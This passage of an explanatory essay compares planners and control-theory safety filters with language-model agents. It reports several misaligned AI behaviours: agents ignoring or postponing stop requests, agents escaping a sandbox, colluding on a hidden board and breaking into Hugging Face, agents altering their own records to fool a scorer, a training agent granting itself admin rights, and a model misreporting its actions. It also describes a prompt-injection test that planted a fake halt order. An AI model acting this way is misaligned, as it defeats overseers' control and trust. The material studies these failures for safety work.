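minimize T(s(N), goal) + G(s(1)) + … + G(s(N))

subject to s(k+1) = M(s(k), a(k))

The task cost T depends on the end of the plan, while the guardrail cost G depends on the whole predicted trajectory. Passing through a dangerous state therefore raises the plan's cost even if the plan ends in a safe one. For long tasks, LeCun stacks several such planners, each with its own guardrails. On a trip from New York to Paris, a higher level might plan to reach the airport, and a lower level would plan how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

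There is a serious case for calling this "safe by design". Developers make a language model safer by training it on examples of good behaviour, so a request unlike those examples may still produce a harmful answer. An objective-driven system can act only through its optimizer. If the guardrails give every harmful state a high enough cost and the world model predicts states correctly, no goal, even a careless or malicious one, can make the optimizer choose a harmful plan. The guardrails also work for goals that nobody tested, as Weld and Etzioni's constraints did for their softbot.

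The scheme follows the same procedure as MPC, as LeCun claims in calling the two identical, but MPC's guarantees depend on more than the procedure. His guardrails are terms in the objective, so they behave like softened limits. Suppose a robot carrying a tray receives a penalty of 1 for each step and another 5 for a step that takes it too close to a child. A route past the child takes ten steps, one of them too close to the child, for a total penalty of 15. A detour takes 18 steps, for a total of 18, so the robot goes past the child. Raising the guardrail penalty to 10 makes the robot take this detour, but it would still go past the child if the detour took 25 steps.

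The lecture also gives no terminal set and no bound on the model's errors, so neither recursive feasibility nor the tube argument applies. LeCun does suggest planning for the worst of several possible outcomes, which provides some of the protection a tube would, but only against outcomes that the model can generate.

A more basic objection is that nobody has specified the guardrail costs. The program has to compute G from a learned state, which is a long list of unlabeled numbers. Engineers can train another network to recognize harm in those numbers, but then the guardrail depends on its training examples, which was the complaint about fine-tuning. If they write G by hand instead, they have to know what the numbers stand for.

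LeCun's 2022 paper also left open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into subgoals. Because the configurator sets the task cost, an error in it would give the optimizer the wrong goal even if every other part worked. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that the proposal has an unsolved technical problem here because it does not explain how to build costs that produce the motivations LeCun wants.

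### AMI Labs since its launch

AMI Labs was less than three months old when it announced its funding in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research results. Tech Times reports that the chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected to need about a year to produce something applicable to real products and planned to start with healthcare, robotics and industrial automation.

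In July, LeCun was still making the general case for world models at a conference in Paris, which *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes. In August, FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, wrote that LeCun had indicated AMI might not have a product for about five years. It also noted that he had joined an investment firm as a partner while remaining AMI's chairman. Forecasters were still estimating when the company would release its first public product or model.

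Outsiders can't tell how far the guardrails have progressed. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch article, uses AMI Labs as its main example of a developer that reveals little about its work. The best public evidence comes from papers by LeCun's academic collaborators and former Meta colleagues.

### A robot arm that plans towards a picture

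*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the clearest working example, Meta's world model V-JEPA 2-AC. An operator gives a robot arm a goal by showing it a picture of the desired result. The researchers first trained a network on a large video collection, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network to predict the effects of the arm's movements. The second network predicts the *representation* of the next image, the list of numbers that the first network computes from it, rather than the image itself.

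The arm chooses each movement as follows:

1. Compute the representations of the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Draw 800 candidate movements at random.
3. Predict the representation that each would lead to, and measure its distance from the goal's representation.
4. Keep the best candidates, draw 800 new ones around them, and continue for ten rounds.
5. Make the chosen movement, take a new picture and start again.

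This is the MPC cycle with a learned model and, in this configuration, a horizon of one step. The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a goal-conditioned policy that they had trained further on the same collection of robot data with hindsight relabelling. Each figure is the average over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each:

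| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results favour planning over a policy, although the samples are small. Success on the last two tasks also depended on two intermediate pictures that people supplied, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The program switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) repeated such tasks with only the final picture, and V-JEPA 2-AC never succeeded. With subgoals chosen by hand, it succeeded 80% of the time. A second planner that generated the subgoals automatically reached 70% with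 the cup and 60% with the box. Generating subgoals is a small version of the job that LeCun assigns to the configurator and the higher levels, and these results show that it can be automated for short tasks.

The operator can change the goal by supplying another picture, which takes effect at the next movement, about 16 seconds later. Correcting the model is harder. The network has to infer from the camera image which way the arm will move, and it makes errors when the robot's base is out of view. The researchers left the model as it was and tried different camera positions until they found one that worked.

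V-JEPA 2-AC's objective contains only the distance to the goal picture and has no guardrail terms. The planner does cap each movement at about 13 centimetres, but the researchers added the cap because larger movements were unlike most of the training data.

Newer systems perform better. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organizes its representation around objects, reports 86.1% success on simulated arm tasks, against 35.2% for the later V-JEPA 2.1. It also found a problem with V-JEPA 2.1's objective. Even with real images in place of predictions, distance in that model's representation was a weaker guide to the arm's physical distance from its goal than distance in Slot-JEPA's. A perfect predictor would not fix this, because closeness to the goal is also measured in the learned representation. *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that planning on a real robot from a single goal picture improved as the world model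 grew.

### How a search finds the model's errors

An optimizer picks the plan with the highest predicted value. That plan may be good, or the model may have overestimated its value, and a large search finds plans of both kinds.

Suppose there are 1,000 plans, each with a true value of 0. The model's prediction for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. These errors average zero, so the model is unbiased. But the best-looking plan has a predicted value of about 3.2, and it delivers 0. Searching more plans makes the disappointment larger:

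| Plans compared | Predicted value of the best-looking plan | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. It doesn't make planning useless, because real plans differ in value. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, then on average

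value delivered = predicted value / (1 + σ²)

When σ = 1, the highest predicted value among 1,000 plans is 4.6, but that plan's actual value is 2.3. When σ = 3, the highest predicted value rises to 10.3, and the actual value of the chosen plan falls to 1.0. A planner with a perfect model would have chosen a plan worth 3.2.

The harm is greater when the model is accurate for familiar plans and inaccurate for strange ones, as learned models tend to be. Suppose 900 familiar plans are each worth 1 and the model's estimates of them are off by about 0.1, while 100 strange plans are each worth 0 and the estimates are off by about 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.3 among the familiar plans and about 2.5 among the strange ones. The optimizer will therefore almost always choose a strange plan and get 0, when any familiar plan would give 1 and a random choice would give 0.9 on average.

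Guardrail costs have the same weakness, since the program computes them from the same predictions. Suppose 1,000 dangerous shortcuts would each reach the goal faster than any safe plan, and the model correctly predicts the danger in 99% of them. The other ten or so appear both safe and fast, so the optimizer chooses one of them. A guardrail that is right 99% of the time on plans drawn at random can therefore fail almost every time against a thorough search. This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are independent, which is pessimistic, but it shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to the safety of an optimized plan.

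Industrial MPC has less trouble of this kind. Its models usually have few parameters, so their errors change smoothly from one plan to the next. The controller also stays near conditions the engineers have measured. The predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC has about 300 million parameters, so it can have far more isolated errors.

### Measured cases and partial cures

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) measured the effect on simulated robot-arm tasks by comparing successful and failed plans for the same task. When the cost function scored the real outcomes, it ranked the successful plan higher in 98% of the pairs. When it scored the model's predictions, it did so in only 25%, below the 50% expected by chance. One would expect this result if the search had picked failing plans because the model predicted better outcomes for them than they actually produced.

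The most direct remedy is to keep the search close to familiar behaviour. With 300 recorded demonstrations per task, restricting the search this way raised the number of tasks solved, out of 112, from 27 to 81 for one world model and from 45 to 78 for another. With a warm start, which gives the search a better starting point, the totals were 72 and 88 respectively.

The same tests revealed a different fault in the benchmark's usual setup, where the goal was 100 steps away but each plan covered only six. In the 44 failures, an expert's opening moves never scored better than the search's candidates, so a better search would not have helped. Distance to a picture of the final scene is a poor terminal cost if the arm first has to move away from its final position.

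In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) report that TD-MPC2, a planner trained on a fixed set of recordings, solved only 12% of the problems in Push-T, a simulated task in which the program pushes a block into a target position. They suspect model exploitation, meaning that the planner generated actions unlike the recorded ones and its predictor wrongly forecast that they would work.

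Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In the example with 900 familiar plans, a penalty of three times each plan's typical error lowers the best familiar plan from 1.3 to 1.0 and the best strange one from 2.5 to −0.5, so the optimizer correctly chooses the familiar plan. But this requires an estimate of the error. Researchers often train several models and use their disagreement as the estimate, which fails when all the models make the same mistake. *CriticJEPA* (2026) instead learns from its training trajectories what plausible plans look like, proposes similar ones and uses the world model only to judge them. It reports more successes with less computation in a simulated maze.

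Replanning also limits the damage from errors in the learned model, because the controller observes the real result of each action before choosing the next. It can retry after a missed grasp, but it can't undo an irreversible mistake such as breaking a glass.

All these restrictions limit a planner's ability to find new means to a new goal, which is one of the main reasons to use one. An operator who enters an unusual goal, perhaps in an emergency, may need a plan that the restrictions exclude.

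### Whether the learned state matches the real one

An engineer can write limits for a learned model only if its numbers correspond to something real. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that they do under certain conditions. LeJEPA trains a network to place representations of neighbouring moments close together and to make the representations as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. The Gaussian requirement stops the network from giving every image the same numbers.

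Let z be the true variables of the scene, such as positions and speeds, and let h(z) be the representation. Suppose that the true variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each one changes between neighbouring moments according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The training loss then reaches its minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The network recovers the true variables, although it may mix them.

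The proof relies on the fact that applying a nonlinear function to a variable makes it harder to predict. A linear feature of z has a correlation of ρ between one moment and the next, a purely quadratic one has ρ², and a purely cubic one has ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A feature that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855, so training can improve it by removing the quadratic half. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds whose variables change independently with additive noise, the result holds only for Gaussian ones.

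They tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints, measuring success with R², which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average. R² reached 0.95 when the arm's poses came from a Gaussian distribution and changed slowly, but never exceeded 0.5 when the images came from an arm trained to reach targets. The second set of images broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate one cause for the lower R².

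The figure of 0.5 measures how much of the representation the joint angles explain. For writing limits, it matters more how well the angles can be recovered from the representation. In the best of these networks, a linear formula recovered the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78, which is better than the 0.5 suggests but still rough. If an angle has a standard deviation of 40 degrees, an R² of 0.80 leaves a typical error of about 18 degrees, and even 0.95 leaves about 9.

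Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to an even random walk. This is difficult in industry, where operators can't explore a chemical reactor at random. Existing plant records are also goal-directed, because a well-controlled plant spends nearly all its time near its setpoints.

The paper's planning theorem says that plans made in the learned representation are as good as plans made with the true variables, provided that rotating the state does not change the costs. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the goal is rotated along with the state. A limit on one variable does not. Suppose the true variables are position p and speed v, and the network has learned

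a = (p + v)/√2 and b = (v − p)/√2

An engineer who wants to keep position at or below 1 might assume that a is the position and write a ≤ 1. At p = 2 and v = −1, a is 0.71, so the guardrail is not triggered even though the position is twice the limit. With some labelled measurements, the engineer could find that p = (a − b)/√2 and write the limit correctly. Linear recovery is therefore useful for safety, but someone still has to measure the quantity being limited.

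*DSReg* (2026) explains that shaping only the distribution of the representation cannot separate the mixed variables, and proposes another method. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to variables such as angles, which return to their starting point after a full turn, and finds distortions when the assumed shape is wrong. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) stresses that a model can predict accurately without recovering the causes of what it predicts, and gives conditions under which a model that includes actions does recover them. The theorem by Klindt and colleagues covers only the representation of the state, so a model still has to learn the effects of actions separately.

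Existing world models are also easily upset by harmless changes to a scene. On the standard Push-T test, Maes and colleagues measured success rates of 94% for a model called LeWM, which uses the LeJEPA approach, 78% for PLDM and 92% for DINO-WM. In a separate robustness test, the scores were lower from the start and usually fell further when the researchers changed one feature:

| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
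|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

None of the colour changes affects how the block moves. Prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so an alarm triggered by large errors would miss many failures or go off during many successes.

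### Goals written for a different model

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warned that even an accurate learned model can make a goal unsafe, because the same people no longer write both the goal and the model. In the disk example, suppose the user believes that the program can only clear caches. "Space free" is then a good goal. Now a learned model adds actions that the program has observed elsewhere, such as deleting documents and removing other people's accounts. The goal has not changed and every prediction may be correct, but the goal is now less complete because it permits plans that the user never considered.

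In work first published in 2023, Mechergui and Sreedharan treat this mismatch as a cause of misspecified goals. The user chooses a goal by imagining what the planner will do, so the choice depends on the user's beliefs about the planner's model. If those beliefs are wrong, a sensible user will enter a goal that leads to something unwanted. Their method uses the goal as evidence of what the user expected and asks questions to find out what the user wants. In the disk example, the user expected a plan that leaves the paper alone, so the program could ask whether the paper has to stay before considering a plan that deletes it.

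A program can easily ask a person whether each of five named facts should stay the same. V-JEPA 2-AC represents each image as a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each position, or 360,448 numbers in all, and a program cannot usefully ask a person the same question about an individual number.

A goal picture specifies too much as well as too little. Unlike "space free", which leaves out almost everything, it includes everything in view. If the operator moved a mug before taking the picture, the mug's new position becomes part of the goal, while a vase just outside the frame isn't protected.

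A learned model may also include the operator, whom hand-written planning models left out. A model trained on video of a workplace might learn, without anyone deciding to add this, that people in yellow vests press a red button and that the robot then stops. Nobody could rule this out by reading the model. If the robot also has an action that affects the button, it meets the conditions that led the delivery robot to lock its console.

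### One model for performance, another for the limits

Control engineers have found a way to use a learned model without making safety depend on it. Aswani, Gonzalez, Sastry and Tomlin published a method in 2013 that they called *learning-based MPC*. The controller keeps two models and feeds the same planned inputs to both. A simple model f, with a known bound on its error, determines whether a plan respects the limits. A learned correction L improves the predictions that determine the plan's cost. The optimization is

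minimize the total cost of y(0), …, y(N)

subject to

- y(k+1) = f(y(k), u(k)) + L(y(k), u(k)), the learned model
- z(k+1) = f(z(k), u(k)), the simple model
- z(k) and u(k) stay within limits tightened as in tube MPC
- z(N) lies in the terminal set
- y(0) and z(0) both equal the measured state

The learned prediction y appears only in the cost function. By the theorem, if the problem has a solution at the start and the simple model's error never exceeds its bound, then the problem has a solution at every later step and the plant stays within its limits, whatever the learned model predicts.

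The x + u plant shows why. Its state is 7, the limit is 8, the setpoint is 9 and the disturbance is at most 0.2. Suppose the learned model wrongly predicts a leak of 0.5 per step. A controller that relied on this model alone would apply the full input of 1, because the model predicts a state of 7.5. The real state would go to 8, and a disturbance could push it to 8.2. In learning-based MPC, the state predicted by the simple model has to stay at or below 7.8, so the input can be at most 0.8 and the real state cannot pass 8.

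The optimizer can still exploit errors in the learned model, but this can only harm performance. With a bad enough model, the controller might waste energy or never approach its setpoint. Aswani and colleagues also prove that if the data are varied enough, the controller's actions converge to those of an MPC that knows the true dynamics. Their group has applied the method to air conditioning and to a small four-rotor helicopter.

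### Checking each action before it takes effect

A *predictive safety filter* applies the same idea to actions from any source, including a goal-conditioned policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger developed the approach from about 2018. The policy proposes an action p, and the filter solves

minimize |u(0) − p|²

subject to the simple model, the tightened limits and a safe terminal set

If some safe plan begins with the action p, the filter passes p on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the action closest to p that begins a safe plan.

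The next state of the runaway plant from earlier is 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1. In this example, x must stay between −3 and 3. At x = 0.9, a policy proposes u = 1, which would take x to 2.8. A check of the next state alone would accept this, but no allowed input can keep x within the limits after that. The filter replaces 1 with −0.8, which takes x to 1, the highest value at which the plant can be held.

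Allowing for disturbances shrinks the safe region and can eliminate it. If disturbances of up to 0.1 are possible, this plant is safe only between −0.9 and 0.9. If they can exceed 0.5, it has no safe region, and no filter can keep it safe.

Goal-conditioned policies lack a separate input for limits, and the filter restores it, so an operator can change the limits without retraining the policy. As in MPC, suddenly tightening the limits can leave the filter without a solution. The filter also doesn't check whether the robot is pursuing the goal it was given. If the operator asks for the sauce and the robot picks up the soup, the filter doesn't intervene, because no limit has been broken.

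Both methods depend on conditions that are hard to meet with a world model learned from images.

The first is a bound on the model's largest error. Tests of neural networks usually report an average error, and Klindt and colleagues also prove only an average bound on how far a representation is from a rotated copy of the true variables. An average squared error of 0.01 is compatible with an error of 10 in one case out of 10,000, and an optimizer may well find that case. The tube of the bilinear Koopman controller from 2026 is only as reliable as the error bound that sets its width.

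The system must also measure the state, or estimate it with an error of known size. A camera can't show what is behind a cupboard door, and the Push-T results suggest that a change of background alone can disrupt the whole process.

Finally, someone has to express the limits in terms of that state. This is easy for "the tank stays below 8 metres", but there is no agreed formula for "do not frighten the patient". Training a network to recognize fright would bring back the problem of guardrails that depend on training examples.

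Some limits on a robot meet all three conditions even if its world model meets none of them. V-JEPA 2-AC receives the position of the arm's hand directly from the robot, separately from the camera image. Suppose the hand always ends within one centimetre of its commanded position and the arm can safely hold still. A filter can then keep the hand inside a marked box, whatever the world model predicts, by keeping every commanded position at least one centimetre inside the box and every path between those positions inside it too. This protects a glass outside the box from the hand, but the safety of a glass inside the box still depends on the learned model because the glass's position isn't measured.

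## Language-model agents given goals in text

An engineer can describe a safe box for a robot's hand in centimetres, but most of the work that people give to software is harder to put into numbers, so they describe it in words. A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It receives a task in its *prompt*, the text it takes as input. It issues a command, receives the result as more text, and repeats this until it stops. It is a goal-parameterized system because an operator can give it a new task in seconds without retraining it. But trained weights turn the words into actions, as in a goal-conditioned policy.

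### Instructions and data in one stream

A planner takes its goal from one part of the task file, and text stored anywhere else cannot change it. A language model receives the operator's instruction, the files it opens and the output of its commands as a single sequence of text. Labels usually mark where each piece came from, but how closely the model follows them depends on its training. Anyone who can write to a file or web page that the agent will open can therefore try to give it a new goal. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

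*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the missing separation between instructions and data, and gave a measure of it that needs only a model's outputs. That paper dealt with single exchanges, but Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models as agents on long tasks in *ShutdownMod*. They planted a message in data that the agents read during command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, claiming that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. An agent that separates instructions from data should carry on working.

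The table compares this with how often the same models failed to comply with genuine stop requests, first as plain text and then with a way to check the sender's cryptographic signature:

| Model | Stopped by the planted message | Genuine stops not followed, no check | Genuine stops not followed, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 of 32 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 32 | 7.3% | 0.4% |
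| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 32 | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 32 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5 of 32 | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| Fable 5 | 1 of 32 | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 of 32 | 47.5% | 11.7% |

Without a check, the models that followed genuine requests most reliably were mostly the ones that a stranger could stop. Only DeepSeek did fairly well at both following genuine requests and resisting a stranger's. The models do separate instructions from data to some extent. They failed to comply with the halt message 3.1% of the time when it arrived as an ordinary request. The same message stopped 64 of 224 runs (29%) when it was planted in data, whereas perfect separation would have resulted in zero.

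A planted sentence can't imitate the operator's signature, so a signature restores part of the planner's separate goal input. Six of the seven models complied more often with a signature. The planted-message figures come from runs without the signature check, so they don't show how well it would have kept out the false requests.

### Trained weights decide what the words mean

A planner can test the goal "space free" exactly by checking whether that fact is in the state, but a language model has no such test for "stop". Biyani and colleagues worded their stop requests in six ways, two of which ended in almost the same order to cease activity and terminate. The reason given in one was that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, and in the other that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text). On Terminal-Bench 2, without the signature check, models failed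 to comply with the overseer version 3.1% of the time and with the budget version 31.1% of the time. In some responses, the model treated the budget warning as a deadline. Kimi, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The timing of a request also affected compliance, even with the check available. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. More of the late responses said that the work was nearly finished. A model-predictive controller has no equivalent tendency, because each new solve ignores the effort already spent. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the session, mainly because it called the request suspicious less often.

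An engineer can't work out these differences from the text of the request, so somebody has to test each wording in each setting, as with the robot policies that followed instructions in one kind of scene and ignored them in another.

### Do models accept being stopped?

Hand-written planning models usually leave out the operator. A language model has learned about people, computers and shutdown from a great deal of text, so it already has the kind of knowledge that led the delivery robot to lock its console. Whether it can act on that knowledge depends on its tools.

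In their main test, Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions, collected 63,000 responses and made the signature check available throughout. The models failed to comply least often on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.8%, and most often on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6%. The failure rate was 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. No model complied every time. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to follow 18.2% of the plainest requests, which just asked it to stop and not continue.

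Researchers disagree about what such tests measure. Biyani and colleagues point out that in earlier tests a model might have mistaken the request for an attack, and their results suggest this matters a great deal. Fable 5's failures on Terminal-Bench 2 disappeared once it could check the sender. But doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because a finished fix had not been submitted.

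It is also unclear how much of this should be called resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop, gave no reason for delay, and then selected "defer" instead of "terminate", which looks more like a mistake with the controls. Where models gave reasons, they mostly doubted the request or put the task first. On SWE-bench Verified, about half gave no reason. A separate model sorted these explanations, and Biyani and colleagues caution that the explanations don't establish why an agent actually continued.

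Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Outside judges found the SWE-chat sessions much harder to recognize as tests than the benchmark sessions. If recognizing a test were the main influence, SWE-chat would probably have the highest failure rate, but its rate lies between the other two. This evidence is inconclusive because the tasks differ in too many other ways.

A stop request typed into a conversation works only if the model cooperates. Remote Agent's disabling command worked from outside the agent, and an operator can also end a language model's program without the model's cooperation. The shutdown tests therefore matter most where an agent could interfere with these outside controls, or where nobody is watching closely enough to use them.

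### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August, on the same day that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with Redwood Research on the inquiry.

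According to METR, the instructions gave each agent a goal, required it to use only the intended weakness, and warned that any other approach would fail. Many tasks could not be solved through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. A classical planner could have reported that no plan exists, but many of these agents looked for other ways to get a passing score.

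About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the unsolved set. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

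The incident gives a concrete case of each difference between a prompt and a planner's goal:

- **Other parties could supply goals.** Agents on the message board assigned work to one another, and METR thinks some may have taken these messages as instructions. The agents ran into the problem themselves after one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began to sign their messages, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.
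- **Training affected how they treated the limit.** OpenAI found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward.
- **The agents reasoned about their evaluator.** They had already worked out the expected answers but assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. At least 20% showed an interest in altering their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful alterations. OpenAI had in fact set up no such check, so the answers alone would have passed.

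None of this is evidence that the agents were trying to stay switched on. Some deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. METR also found that the reasoning about altered records was always aimed at the automated scorer, not people. These findings are seriously limited because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR says it can't rule out that its analysis was misleading.

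The incident is little evidence of whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier evaluation in which agents were misusing the same internal service, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service failed, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. It noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, after the attack was over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings.

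Text can still have a strong effect on such models. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Because the instructions and software changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. The break-ins also only became less frequent, whereas a hard constraint would have excluded them from every plan, at least in the planner's model.

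### Did the agents do what people asked?

LeCun, as quoted earlier, says the agents did what people had asked and blames leaky sandboxes. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun also made the point about sandboxes to Fortune. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues similarly, under the heading "Obedience, not rebellion", that the agents broke out to serve an assigned goal and that real agency would require the ability to refuse a task. Yet it also reports that a minority of the agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical and out of scope.

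The inadequate sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. OpenAI admits that its controls were inadequate and now says that they must be independent of one another, as the process industry requires of its protection layers. The agents did what people asked only if the request was for a passing score, but the written instructions also set a limit, which the agents broke. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

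The Korea Times opinion article *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) blames training that optimizes narrow measures of success. It quotes an agent's reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI's evidence about rewarded cheating supports this explanation. If it is correct, a better sandbox would contain the behaviour but leave the tendency in place.

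The same tendency led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, as the company announced on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also failed to report its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks without giving up early, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope.

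A planner's designer doesn't face this tradeoff in the same form. Giving the search more time makes it more persistent, but every plan still has to satisfy the same constraints. In GPT-6.1 Astra, training shaped both persistence and adherence to limits, so improving one could damage the other. Repairing the model is also slow. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will look for the cause and then use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, whereas engineers would only have to edit a planner's list of constraints.

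Incidents continued in October. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus responded to a New York Times report about Anthropic's agents and compared them to cars with defective brakes.

### Giving the planning to a planner

People can also keep the convenience of ordinary language while leaving the choice of actions to a classical planner. In a design called LLM+P, the work proceeds like this:

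1. An engineer writes the domain, which lists the types of fact and the available actions.
2. A language model turns the user's request into a formal task, with an initial state and a goal.
3. A classical planner solves the task.
4. The language model describes the plan in ordinary words, or another program carries it out.

Step 3 restores soundness, the independent check by VAL, and completeness if the planner is complete. A sentence planted in a data file can't influence the search itself, but it can influence step 2 if the translator reads that file. A careful designer would therefore show the translator only the operator's message and take the initial state from a trusted source.

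The translation itself has no such guarantee. Suppose a user with the full disk from earlier writes, "Free some space, but keep my paper where it is." The table gives one correct translation and three faulty ones:

| What the language model writes | What the planner does | Does anything detect the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: space free, paper on disk | Deletes the cache | There is no error |
| Goal: space free | May delete the paper | No |
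| Goal: space free, paper backed up | Copies the paper to tape, then may delete the original | No |
| Correct goal, but the initial state omits the cache | Reports that no plan exists | Yes |

The planner exposes a translation error only if the error makes the problem malformed or unsolvable. VAL accepts the plans in the second and third rows because it checks them against the same faulty task. A translator can therefore produce solvable problems nearly every time and still get many of them wrong. Errors are also more likely in longer descriptions. If the translator has to write 50 facts and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole description is right only about 60% of the time. Measuring accuracy properly requires comparing the written problem with the intended one. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) cites Planetarium, a benchmark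 for such translations.

The user can help by reading the goal before the planner runs. A goal with two facts is easy to read, and a missing "paper on disk" is much easier to spot there than in a model's weights. Reading the goal offers less protection when it contains hundreds of facts.

In LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes a plan, separate programs check it and return any errors, and the model tries again. If the checkers are correct, no invalid plan gets through. This restores soundness but not completeness, because the model may never propose a valid plan even if one exists. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) explores using a language model to help a planner with its search. If the planner can still search the whole space, a bad suggestion only slows it down.

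### How well language models now plan alone

These hybrids arose when language models were poor planners. That has changed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems from eight competition domains and checked every plan with VAL. They also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner but deprives a language model of helpful words such as "truck". The table lists the number of problems solved by the three planners and four of the language models:

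| System | Type | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |

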